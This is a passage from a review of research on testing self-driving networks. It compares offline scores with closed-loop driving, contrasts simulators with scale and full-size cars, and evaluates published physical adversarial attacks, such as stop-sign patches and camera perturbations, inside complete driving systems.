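No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The best one had seemed 90% accurate before the team ran the extra scenarios. A tester who relied on it to skip 100 half-hour simulations would save 50 hours but get about 29 wrong verdicts. Most of these would probably be missed failures, because almost all the disagreements in the 90 scenarios were.

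Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the differences between the rules to differences between the networks. Autumn and Chauffeur use only part of each image, while Komanda uses all of it, which may be why only Komanda's rules involve buildings. Chauffeur steers badly on curves in both offline and closed-loop tests, so its results from the two often agree there.

Another, more general reason for the low accuracy is probably that a list of road and weather features doesn't include the order of a network's errors or its ability to steer back after drifting.

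Ul Haq and colleagues identify one case where offline testing should be enough. If a network only warns the driver, its outputs don't affect the next image, so its errors can't build up.

### A replication on a scale car

Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 because they had three objections to the original conference study. One was that Ul Haq and colleagues had paired real and simulated sequences by steering angle, so the paired images could look quite different. Another was that the simulator's autopilot supplied the correct angles but followed a different path from the network, so the angles didn't correspond to the images the network saw as it left its lane.

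The remaining objection was that the error was averaged over the whole scenario. Suppose a network errs by 0.5° for 27 seconds and then by 10° for the three seconds before the car leaves the road. Its average error over the whole drive is 1.45°, which is low enough to pass.

The replication used the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera and a top speed of 5 km/h. It drove on a printed track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and a simulator reproduced both the car and the track. Stocco and colleagues trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for each setting. They also used CycleGAN to make real images look simulated, which addressed the objection that the pairs were dissimilar.

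They then applied 18 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to the camera images while the networks drove. For each network and setting, they compared 18 safe, uncorrupted cases to 18 laps in which corrupted images led the car off the track.

The offline test for each failure used the 63 frames from the three seconds before the car left the track. A program matched each frame to the most structurally similar image from the same part of the track in the human-driven training laps, and used the human's steering angle for that image as the label. The network failed the offline test if its average error over the 63 frames reached 0.1 on the steering scale, which Ul Haq and colleagues equate with 2.5°.

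| | Autumn, simulator | Chauffeur, simulator | Autumn, scale car | Chauffeur, scale car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cases that passed | 18 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Failures caught | 16 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the simulator, offline and closed-loop tests agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the scale car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn. For Chauffeur on the car, the listed counts give 81% agreement, but the paper's text reports 86% and no missed failures. The totals in the paper's table match the text, so the correct counts are probably 18 failures caught and none missed.

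Stocco and colleagues also applied the original method, which averages over the whole lap, to the simulated laps. According to their table, it missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's 18, so the tests disagreed in 31% and 25% of cases. The text gives 50% and 22%, which would require 18 and 8 missed failures. By either count, the original method missed more than half of the 36 failures, while the new method missed two. This is good evidence that the method of comparison affects the result. The team changed both the window and the labels, so the counts don't show how much each change contributed.

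### A window chosen after the failure

Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline errors do correlate with driving quality if the tester compares the right frames, those from the three seconds before a failure. The tester can choose these frames only after the car has failed, and they come from the network's own drive, so the method requires a closed-loop test before the offline one. It can help an engineer find out what went wrong, but it doesn't show that a test on stored recordings would have predicted the failure, which is what Ul Haq and colleagues had examined.

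The objection about the autopilot's path raises the same issue. Replacing the autopilot's images with images from the network's own drive makes the labels more relevant, but it also removes a main reason offline and closed-loop tests disagree.

A tester could address the point about averaging without running the car by calculating the average error over every three-second stretch of a recording and reporting the highest. Neither team tried this. It would probably catch more failures than one overall average but also raise more false alarms.

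The choice of safe cases is a further weakness. Every failing case had corrupted images and every safe case had clean ones, so a program that only detected corruption would have sorted all 36 cases correctly. To measure false alarms properly, the team would have needed corrupted laps that the network drove safely. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier study by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella with the same type of car and track, Chauffeur completed 32 of 95 corrupted laps in the simulator without leaving the track. If its steering error was high on many of those laps, the replication's agreement figures are too favourable.

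The safe cases are probably not independent either. For each network and setting, all 18 came from a single uncorrupted lap. A lap takes about eight seconds at the car's top speed, so if each case lasted three seconds, most must have overlapped.

Even with clean images, the offline test raised false alarms in a quarter of the safe cases on the scale car. Stocco and colleagues examined the four false alarms from the Autumn network and found that the network and the human drove differently. In one case, the human corrected the car's path after a bend while the network steered straight ahead. In another, the network began to turn a few frames before the human did. Both ways of driving kept the car on the track, but the offline test counted the network's steering as wrong because it differed from the human's.

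The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ul Haq and colleagues show that an average over a whole recording missed between half and four fifths of the failures in their scenarios. Stocco and colleagues show that large errors usually occur just before a failure, so a tester who checks the right part of a recording can find signs of the failure there.

### From the simulator to the scale car

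Most closed-loop results come from simulators, which may poorly predict how a physical car drives. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues trained versions of three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, for the simulator and for the scale car, and had each drive 50 laps with clean images.

The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the cars' positions on the track differed significantly for all three networks. The difference was large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. The physical car drove less smoothly, with sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this is because real images are noisier and the car's motors take time to respond. The distribution of steering angles doesn't record their order or where on the track they occurred, so a tester who compared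 only the distributions would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The team then ran 570 laps with corrupted images, half in the simulator and half on the car. They scored the severity of each lap from 0 for a safe lap to 15 for a car that left the track in the first section and did not return. The score was the same in both settings for 58% of the corruptions and strengths, worse on the car for 27%, and worse in the simulator for 15%. In a further 72 laps with adversarial patterns, the score was never worse on the car but was worse in the simulator in 44% of cases.

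Passing in the simulator was therefore only moderate evidence that the networks would be safe on the car. They handled 86 test conditions safely in the simulator but left the track in 25 of them on the car. Stocco and colleagues could predict many of these failures from the networks' dropout uncertainty in the simulator, which Attaoui and Pastore also tried as a sign of unreliability in ORBIT. Running only the more uncertain half of the conditions on the car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures and saved 44 runs.

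Results also differ between simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested lane-keeping systems in the Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG simulators. In one example, the same network on the same 70-metre road kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in the other two. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others.

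An offline test is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with a closed-loop test. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, counted a failure as missed by the offline test when the car strayed in PreScan, but some of those cars might have stayed in their lanes in another simulator. Likewise, some of the offline test's false alarms might have proved correct in another simulator.

### Comparisons of newer networks

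The networks in these studies output a single steering angle. Newer networks output a path, and offline tests usually measure its distance from the human driver's path, called the L2 error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with the driving score from CARLA, using published results for seven such networks.

| Network | L2 error | Driving score |
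|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.6 |

UniAD has the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. TCP is worst on both measures, so a very high error may still be a warning sign. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean a lower error always goes with better driving. The figures in the table give a weaker correlation of about −0.14. With only seven networks, neither value differs reliably from zero. Wang and colleagues found that a score that checks the predicted path for collisions and progress matched the driving score more closely.

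The L2 error can be misleading because most recorded driving is so simple that continuing at the current speed and in the current direction comes close to what the human did. Wang and colleagues cite a small network that matched the best offline results on nuScenes using only the car's speed and acceleration.

Harder scenes may make an offline test more informative. *DriveE2E* (2025) scored five end-to-end networks offline and in closed loop on a more varied set of recorded traffic scenes. AD-MLP, a simple network that also relies on the car's own motion, had both the highest L2 error and the worst closed-loop driving. The two tests still gave conflicting results for UniAD and VAD, so the offline score couldn't replace closed-loop testing even on these scenes.

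Offline and closed-loop results can disagree for additional reasons with newer networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that offline tests often penalise a safe path that differs from the human driver's, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Closed-loop scores also depend on the controller that turns the path into steering and braking, the simulator's physics and chance.

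Training a network to improve its offline score can make its driving less safe. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop experiments in which networks trained this way sometimes made faster progress but kept a smaller safety margin.

Offline scores seem most useful for comparing versions of the same network, such as before and after retraining on more data. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that offline error and closed-loop failure rate fell together predictably within one family of designs as the team added data and computing power, but this relationship did not hold across different designs.

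## Adversarial attacks measured in a complete driving system

An attack can hide a stop sign from a detector in most frames without affecting the car's behavior, because the car may need only a few detections to stop. Researchers have therefore run attacked networks inside complete driving systems to see how the vehicle responds.

### What attack papers measured

Shen and colleagues reviewed how 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems evaluated their methods. Their tables have 63 entries, because some papers cover several components. In 47 of the entries (74.6%), the researchers tested only the component under attack. In the other 16, they also tested the driving system in some way. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4% of the work included a system test. Earlier reviews found such tests in all the attack papers on drones and in 94% of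 those on speech recognition. Part of the reason for the difference is that a suitable test vehicle costs about $250,000.

The review names two gaps between an attack on a network and an attack on a car:

- **From the system to the network.** An attacker can put stickers on a sign or shine a laser at a sensor, but can't set individual pixels.
- **From the network to the system.** A wrong output from one network may not change what the car does.

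The *DeepBillboard* team's roadside test dealt only with the first gap.

Shen and colleagues then tested three published attacks that hide stop signs. They used a simulated car with a detector, tracker, planner and controller in 45 scenarios, which combined five speeds, three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather. One attack, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres, yet the car ran the sign only at 10 mph, the lowest speed. The other two, RP2 and SIB, never made the car run the sign. All three worked well at close range, but by then the tracker had registered the sign and the car was already set to stop. At 10 mph the car approached so slowly that the tracker eventually dropped the sign.

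### Stop signs filmed on a real road

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, based a similar test on real video. They chose the most effective published stop-sign attack for each of four detectors and added a second one for YOLOv3. They rebuilt two of the attacks, RP2 and FTE, because the code was not available. For the SIB attack, they used sign images from its designers. As a check, they repeated RP2's original outdoor test and got a success rate of 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%.

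The signs were printed at full size, set up beside a road and filmed in nine distance bands, from 45 metres down to 4 metres. Many earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do. Each detection rate comes from at least 400 frames.

The team then applied these rates in a simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in one band, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections in that band. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and conventional controllers. The car drove towards the sign ten times at each speed, from varying starting positions.

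| Detector | Attack | Attacked sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

The third column is the paper's component success rate, the average miss rate over the nine bands. The fourth is the same average for an ordinary sign, calculated from the paper's detection rates. The RP2 attack added only about 5 percentage points to its 71.2% rate, because YOLOv2 misses an ordinary sign almost as often. YOLOv2 never detects an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine bands lie beyond that distance.

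Wang and colleagues used a different pre-trained version of Faster R-CNN, and SIB's rate against it may be low because the pattern did not transfer.

### Why the car still stopped

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Wang and colleagues give a stopping distance of about 15 metres at 30 mph, which corresponds to hard braking at 6 m/s². At the same rate, the car needs about 10 metres at 25 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. To prevent the car from stopping in time, an attack has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is closer to the sign than its stopping distance.

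The table shows how often three of the detectors found the sign at the distances that matter.

| Distance | YOLOv2, ordinary | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv3, ordinary | YOLOv3, SIB | YOLOv5, ordinary | YOLOv5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
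| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |

At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. In the 5 metres before that point, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the system was tracking the sign early enough to brake. The attack worked almost perfectly beyond 25 metres, but missing the sign at that distance did not affect whether the car braked in time.

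The attacks in Shen and colleagues' simulation failed for a different reason. They were strong close to the sign, but by then the tracker had already registered it. Neither problem is visible in an average over all distances.

### How far the null result reaches

Four of the fifteen 0% results for attacked signs are doubtful. The first table gives 0% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and for YOLOv3 at 35 mph, but a later table in the same paper omits these cases. The paper says the later table includes only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. At 35 mph a car using YOLOv2 could hardly do so, because it can't detect the sign until it is too close to stop in time.

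Ten runs for each attack at each speed is also a small sample, so even with no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as about 26%. The simulator deleted detections independently of one another, so it probably produced fewer long gaps than real video would, making the tracker less likely to drop the sign.

The result also depends on how the car tracks objects and how hard it brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. With braking at 6 m/s², there were still no violations. At 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Stopping from 35 mph at this lower rate takes about 36 metres, and at that range YOLOv5 has trouble detecting even an ordinary sign, so some of these violations might have happened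 without the attack.

The results were much worse for pedestrians. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. The collision rate was zero for both YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 at 25 mph, but at 35 mph it was 80% for YOLOv3 and 60% for YOLOv5. Attacks that Wang and colleagues designed with the whole system in mind raised stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points, so the null result does not prove safety.

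Commercial cars may be harder to fool with attacks that hide a traffic sign. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), their sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign.

### End-to-end systems in simulation

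Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end systems in CARLA, InterFuser and Transfuser, both of which combine cameras with lidar. Each drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. The attacks altered only the camera images, and the team made them without any access to the two systems:

- a blur that imitates the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser
- coloured stripes that imitate electromagnetic interference
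- a faint pattern that makes object detectors report objects that aren't there

The simulation ran at 20 steps per second, and the team attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table gives CARLA driving scores for the weaker of two ghost-object patterns and the strongest of three interference levels.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
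| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | All | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference | All | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Blurring every frame severely reduced both systems' scores, and blurring frames less often did less damage. The other attacks showed no such relationship between frequency and damage. Across all settings, 5 of the 36 scores under attack were no lower than the score without an attack.

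Chance probably explains much of this. The scores seem to come from single runs, since the penalties are exact products of CARLA's fixed factors for individual offences. One collision with another vehicle lowers the score by 40 points, and whether it happens can depend on where a stripe falls at a critical moment. The drop to almost zero under constant blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but the difference between 60 and 70 means little.

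The offences also matter more than the steering. With the stronger ghost-object pattern on every frame, Transfuser had a driving score of only 5.4. Its average distance from the lane centre was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.23 metres without an attack, so measuring only lane-keeping would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

Under attack, InterFuser generally lost less performance than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, a module that restricts the network's commands. The same caution made InterFuser stop needlessly so often that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

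Other modules can also correct a network's errors under attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving systems, with their code unchanged, by placing printed patterns in CARLA scenes. Two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the path deviates too far. Some patterns caused a network to produce wrong steering, but the GPS rule or the controller cancelled the effect. Patterns meant to stop the car often worked on several systems, while those meant to steer it had to be tailored more to each one.

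*ReasonBreak* (2026) tries to separate an attack's effect from ordinary variation between runs. It subtracts the deviation measured in a run without an attack, and counts the attack as a success only if the average excess over a series of consecutive steps exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) records separately whether the car left the road, hit something or stood still, because a car that stands still and one that swerves off the road can both get a low route score.

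### Small self-driving vehicles

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on hardware instead of in simulation. Their main vehicle was the Yahboom X3, a small research robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network picks a target point on the road from each camera frame, and a simple controller steers towards it. The system has no tracker. The team ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

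| Attack | Steering deviation | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Random noise in the image | 0.196 | 1.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| False lane lines projected on the road | 0.274 | None |
| PGD | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.083 | 74.8% |

PGD moved the steering most among these attacks, but the vehicle's own computer had to calculate the perturbations, which slowed the whole system. The slowdown alone probably explains little of the deviation, because dropping about as many frames had a small effect. A bigger doubt is how much of the deviation came from random noise, which also moved the steering. PGD started from a random point within its limit and took ten steps, each a hundredth of that limit, so most of the change to the image was random.

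Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the robot's steering differed from the average in normal driving, not whether the robot left its lane or hit anything. A sharp correction back towards the track would therefore also count as a deviation. Although the robot drove in closed loop, the score reflects the network's output more than the outcome of the drive.

Liu and colleagues designed the MetAdv platform to transfer attacks from simulation to laboratory robots and commercial cars, but their paper describes the equipment and reports no results.

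### Pedestrians who carry a pattern together

Most of the sign attacks above hide something real, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make a car stop for a sign that didn't exist. They put an adversarial pattern, disguised as a red camellia flower, on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians at a junction in CARLA. They attacked Simlingo, a driving system that describes the scene in words before it chooses its commands. It was the only one of the 27 systems they tried that reliably stopped at real stop signs and drove on when there was none.

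Either one pedestrian carried the whole pattern, or two carried half each so that the halves lined up to the camera. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car came to a full stop and reported a stop sign.

| T-shirts | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
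| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only pairs of walking pedestrians stopped the car. According to the team, walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so the car slowed down before the junction. For the adversarial pattern, the difference between five stops and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence that the adversarial pattern itself mattered is much weaker. The adversarial flower produced five stops, the ordinary flower three and plain T-shirts one, and with ten runs these differences could easily be due to chance. In offline tests, YOLOv5, the network used to make the pattern, mistook the adversarial flower for a stop sign 32.6% of the time and the ordinary flower 0.7% of the time. Simlingo, a different network, reported stop signs about equally often for both flowers.

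With a single standing pedestrian, Simlingo wrongly reported a stop sign about 18 times per run when the pedestrian's T-shirt carried the pattern and 10 times when it was plain. The car never stopped for any of these reported signs.

### With and without a tracker

The cars in the stop-sign tests had a tracker to filter out brief errors. The small robot sends each new target point straight to the steering, so brief errors affect it directly. For Transfuser, disturbing fewer than two frames per second sometimes coincided with a collision.

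These experiments do not show that end-to-end networks are easier to attack. The stop-sign attacks changed one object, while the blur and interference covered the entire camera image, and a detector might not have found the sign through that much blur either. None of the studies ran the same attack on the same car with and without a tracker. Wang and colleagues came closest by changing the tracker's settings, but the braking rate mattered at least as much as those settings.

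Some end-to-end systems also have other safeguards, such as InterFuser's safety controller and the GPS rules in NEAT and TCP. These can limit a dangerous command even when the error persists, which a tracker can't do. A tracker can also prolong an error, as in Jia and colleagues' attack.

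## The same perturbations on a full-size vehicle

Most of the closed-loop results so far come from simulators, and the rest from small vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues moved from recorded data to a full-size car on a public street, applying the 41 camera perturbations in Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco's *PerturbationDrive* (2026) and 31 lidar perturbations.

### The car, the street and the two driving systems

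The car is a Volkswagen Passat plug-in hybrid with five cameras, three lidars and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. The street is 450 metres long, with two-way traffic and a 30 km/h speed limit. It has three curves but no junctions, pedestrian crossings or lane markings, and parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane. A driving system therefore has to work out where there is room to drive.

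The team tested two systems on the car. One is an end-to-end steering network modelled on DAVE-2 and trained on about 292,000 images from 150 drives along this street. The training drives took place in autumn and the tests in winter.

The other system is Autoware Mini, a modular stack that detects obstacles with lidar. Its detector removes the ground points, groups the remaining points by how close together they are, and draws a box around each group. A planner then adjusts the car's path to avoid the boxes. The lidar tests measure how the stack responds to damaged point clouds. Their results may not apply to learned detectors such as PointPillars, because Autoware Mini's detector is not a neural network.

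### From a recording to live driving

For the offline test, the team recorded 128 seconds of driving on a cloudy day, which gave 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. They applied each camera perturbation at five severities and each lidar perturbation at three. The camera score is the mean squared difference between the network's steering on the altered images and on the originals, so it measures how much the steering changed, not how far it was from a human driver's. The lidar score is the share of originally detected objects that the stack still detected after the perturbation.

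Next, they replayed recorded data on the car's computers to see whether each perturbation ran fast enough. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along part of the street.

The team started each live test at the highest severity and, if the car failed, tried the next severity down. The car failed if it left the road, touched an obstacle such as a parked car, steered far too much or too little in a bend, or steered so erratically at the start that the run could not begin. The team did 119 live runs, roughly one for each combination of perturbation and severity it tried.

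### Perturbations too slow for the road

The camera supplies about 30 images per second, so a perturbation has 33 milliseconds to alter each image before the next one arrives. The lidar supplies five point clouds per second, which leaves 200 milliseconds to alter each one. A slower perturbation would give the driving system old data, and a tester could not tell whether the perturbation or the delay caused a failure.

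Five camera perturbations were too slow: zoom blur (290 milliseconds on average), fog (288), phase scrambling (124), Poisson noise (48) and rain (40). The camera tests on the road therefore left out synthetic fog and rain, which testers have studied offline since DeepTest.

Eleven lidar perturbations also exceeded the limit, including three models of snow, two of fog and one of rain. The slowest snow model took 36 seconds per point cloud. At 20 km/h, the car would travel 200 metres in that time, nearly half the length of the street.

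The team's faster substitutes for lidar snow, rain and fog, based on the Beer–Lambert law, take less than 2 milliseconds on average, but they affect detection differently from the models they replace. In the offline test, the stack kept 77% of its detections in the substitute fog, compared with 95% and 88% in the two slower versions. The car later failed at all three severities of the substitute fog, and it might have done better with the milder models. The snow substitute was milder than two of the slow models, keeping 89% of detections compared with 35% and 43%.

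### How well the offline scores predicted failures

For the camera network, the rank correlation between offline squared error and live failure rate was 0.56. For the lidar stack, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40. Errors in the position of detected objects and failure rate had a correlation of only 0.19, which could be due to chance.

The table groups the perturbations that reached the road by their offline score, averaged over all severities.

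| System | Average offline score | Perturbations driven live | Failed at top severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Squared error above 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Camera network | Squared error of 0.3 to 1.0 | 9 | 5 |
| Camera network | Squared error below 0.3 | 21 | 4 |
| Lidar stack | Under 80% of detections kept | 5 | 4 |
| Lidar stack | 80% to 95% kept | 10 | 9 |
| Lidar stack | Over 95% kept | 5 | 3 |

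A large offline error reliably predicted that the camera network would drive unsafely, but the network could also drive unsafely when the error was small. The lidar stack failed under most perturbations at the highest severity, even when it had kept nearly all its detections in offline tests.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also listed the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity, once by offline squared error and once by live failure rate. For the camera network, the two lists did not overlap. They conclude that offline scores do not reliably identify the most harmful perturbations.

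The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Each combination had only one live run, so its failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. About half of the 70 or so camera runs failed, so about 36 combinations tie for worst, and the choice of five among them is arbitrary. Even if the five combinations with the highest offline errors had all failed on the road, five picked at random from the 36 would include none of them 45% of the time.

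The correlation of 0.56 may be slightly too high. Its reported margin of error, 0.46 to 0.64, is much narrower than 70 runs would normally give, but about right for 180 results, one for each combination of 36 perturbations and five severities. The team therefore probably counted the milder severities that they never drove as passes. Milder severities usually have lower offline errors too, so counting them as passes would strengthen the correlation.

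### A missed failure and a false alarm

High-pass filtering keeps the edges and fine detail in an image and removes gradual changes in brightness. Its offline squared error averaged 0.10 in squared radians, which corresponds to a typical change of about 18° at the steering wheel. Gaussian noise and impulse noise had the same average error. At top severity, the car completed the route with each type of noise but collided after 96% of the route with high-pass filtering.

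The offline error was about 0.10 at every severity, so it did not distinguish the highest severity, where the car collided, from the second-highest, where it completed the route. The car was also not drifting steadily further off course. Its average cross-track error, measured here from the paths it took without perturbations, was 0.80 metres before the collision and 0.83 metres in the completed run.

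Several other perturbations also caused collisions near the end of the route. A small steering error there may have been enough to cause a crash. But the team drove each severity only once, so the difference between the two runs could also be due to chance.

Simulated raindrops on the lens had an average squared error of 0.80, eight times as high. At the worst severity the error was 1.88, a typical change of 79° at the steering wheel. The study set no offline pass mark, but with a limit of 0.5, the network would have passed with high-pass filtering and failed with raindrops. On the road, the car completed the route with raindrops at the worst severity. It steered more smoothly than in the completed run with high-pass filtering, but its average cross-track error was higher, at 1.11 metres.

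When the team later drove the same network in real raindrops, it failed in all three runs. The offline test may therefore have given the right warning about real raindrops, and its result may look like a false alarm only because the synthetic drops were too easy on the road. The comparison is not exact, because the later runs took place at another time and on a longer route.

### Obstacles that vanish and reappear

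Most of the lidar stack's failures were collisions, and they did not always follow a large loss of detections. With uniform noise, the stack kept 94% of its detections offline on average, but the car collided after 10% of the route. When the team deleted points at random, the stack kept 74%, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the timing of the missed detections matters more than their number. During the live runs, they saw vehicles vanish from the stack's detections and reappear a few frames later. The planner may then steer towards a space that is not free, or keep changing its path. At five point clouds per second and 20 km/h, the Passat moves 1.1 metres between point clouds. If a parked car vanishes from three in a row, the Passat travels more than 3 metres without detecting it.

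This would be a real example of consecutive misses, but the evidence is indirect. The team reported how often the stack detected vehicles within 5 metres only for runs that the car completed, so the figures, the lowest of which was 94%, do not cover detections before a crash. They also did not report how long the gaps in detection lasted.

False detections could be another cause. The offline score counts the original objects that remain, but not the new ones that appear. Noise might create groups of points where there is no obstacle, and the planner would then steer around them. Comparing the boxes in the failed runs with the real positions of the parked cars would help separate the two explanations.

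### Retraining on perturbed images

The team then made one perturbed copy of each training image, with a random perturbation and severity, and trained the camera network further on both sets of images. They tested the original and retrained networks by driving the full street three times in each of five real conditions.

| Condition | Original network: runs completed | Where its failed runs ended | Retrained network: runs completed |
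|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network completed all 12 runs in difficult conditions, while the original completed one. It also stayed slightly closer to the reference path in normal conditions, with an average cross-track error of 1.02 metres, compared with 1.18 for the original.

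This is stronger evidence than DeepTest's retraining result because the mud, water and sunlight were real. None of the 41 perturbations simulates a wet road, yet the retrained network handled one. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that varied perturbations can make a network more robust even if they look unrealistic. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) had also found that training on perturbed images improved driving in unfamiliar simulated environments.

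Unlike the DESIGNATE study, the experiment did not include a comparison network that received the same amount of further training on unaltered images. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from one completed run to 12, but it could explain the small gain in normal conditions. Both networks also drove the street they had trained on, so the results do not show how either would perform in bad weather on an unfamiliar road.

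### One street, one car and few runs

Training and testing on the same street may affect the other results too. A network that has learned to steer by a particular wall or hedge may still steer correctly when a perturbation hides the edge of the road, or it may fail when the perturbation hides that wall or hedge. The team point out that the parked cars changed from day to day, so the network could not just repeat a memorised path. Tests on a second street would show how much the ranking of perturbations depends on the street used.

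The low speed also limits the results, because a steady steering error that the car tolerated at 20 km/h would take it four times as far off course in the same time at 40 km/h.

Testing the highest severity first saved time, but it assumes that a car that passes there would also pass at milder severities. The offline results cast doubt on this assumption for three camera perturbations. Replacing the image with an edge drawing changed the steering less as severity rose, and simulated lightning and zigzag lines had their largest effect at middle severities. The car passed all three at the highest severity, so the team never tested it at the severities with larger offline errors.

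Conditions on a real road also change between runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that experiments with the same test vehicle may not be comparable across sessions or days. To limit this problem, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested all the camera perturbations in quick succession on one day and the lidar perturbations on another. Comparisons within each group are therefore fairer than comparisons between the camera network and the lidar stack, which also drove slightly different routes.

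### Other real-vehicle studies

Few studies let a perturbed network control a full-size car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 76 used a full-size vehicle and only 8 tested a complete end-to-end system. Some studies with entirely real data used only recordings, so there were fewer live driving tests than the word "real" may suggest.

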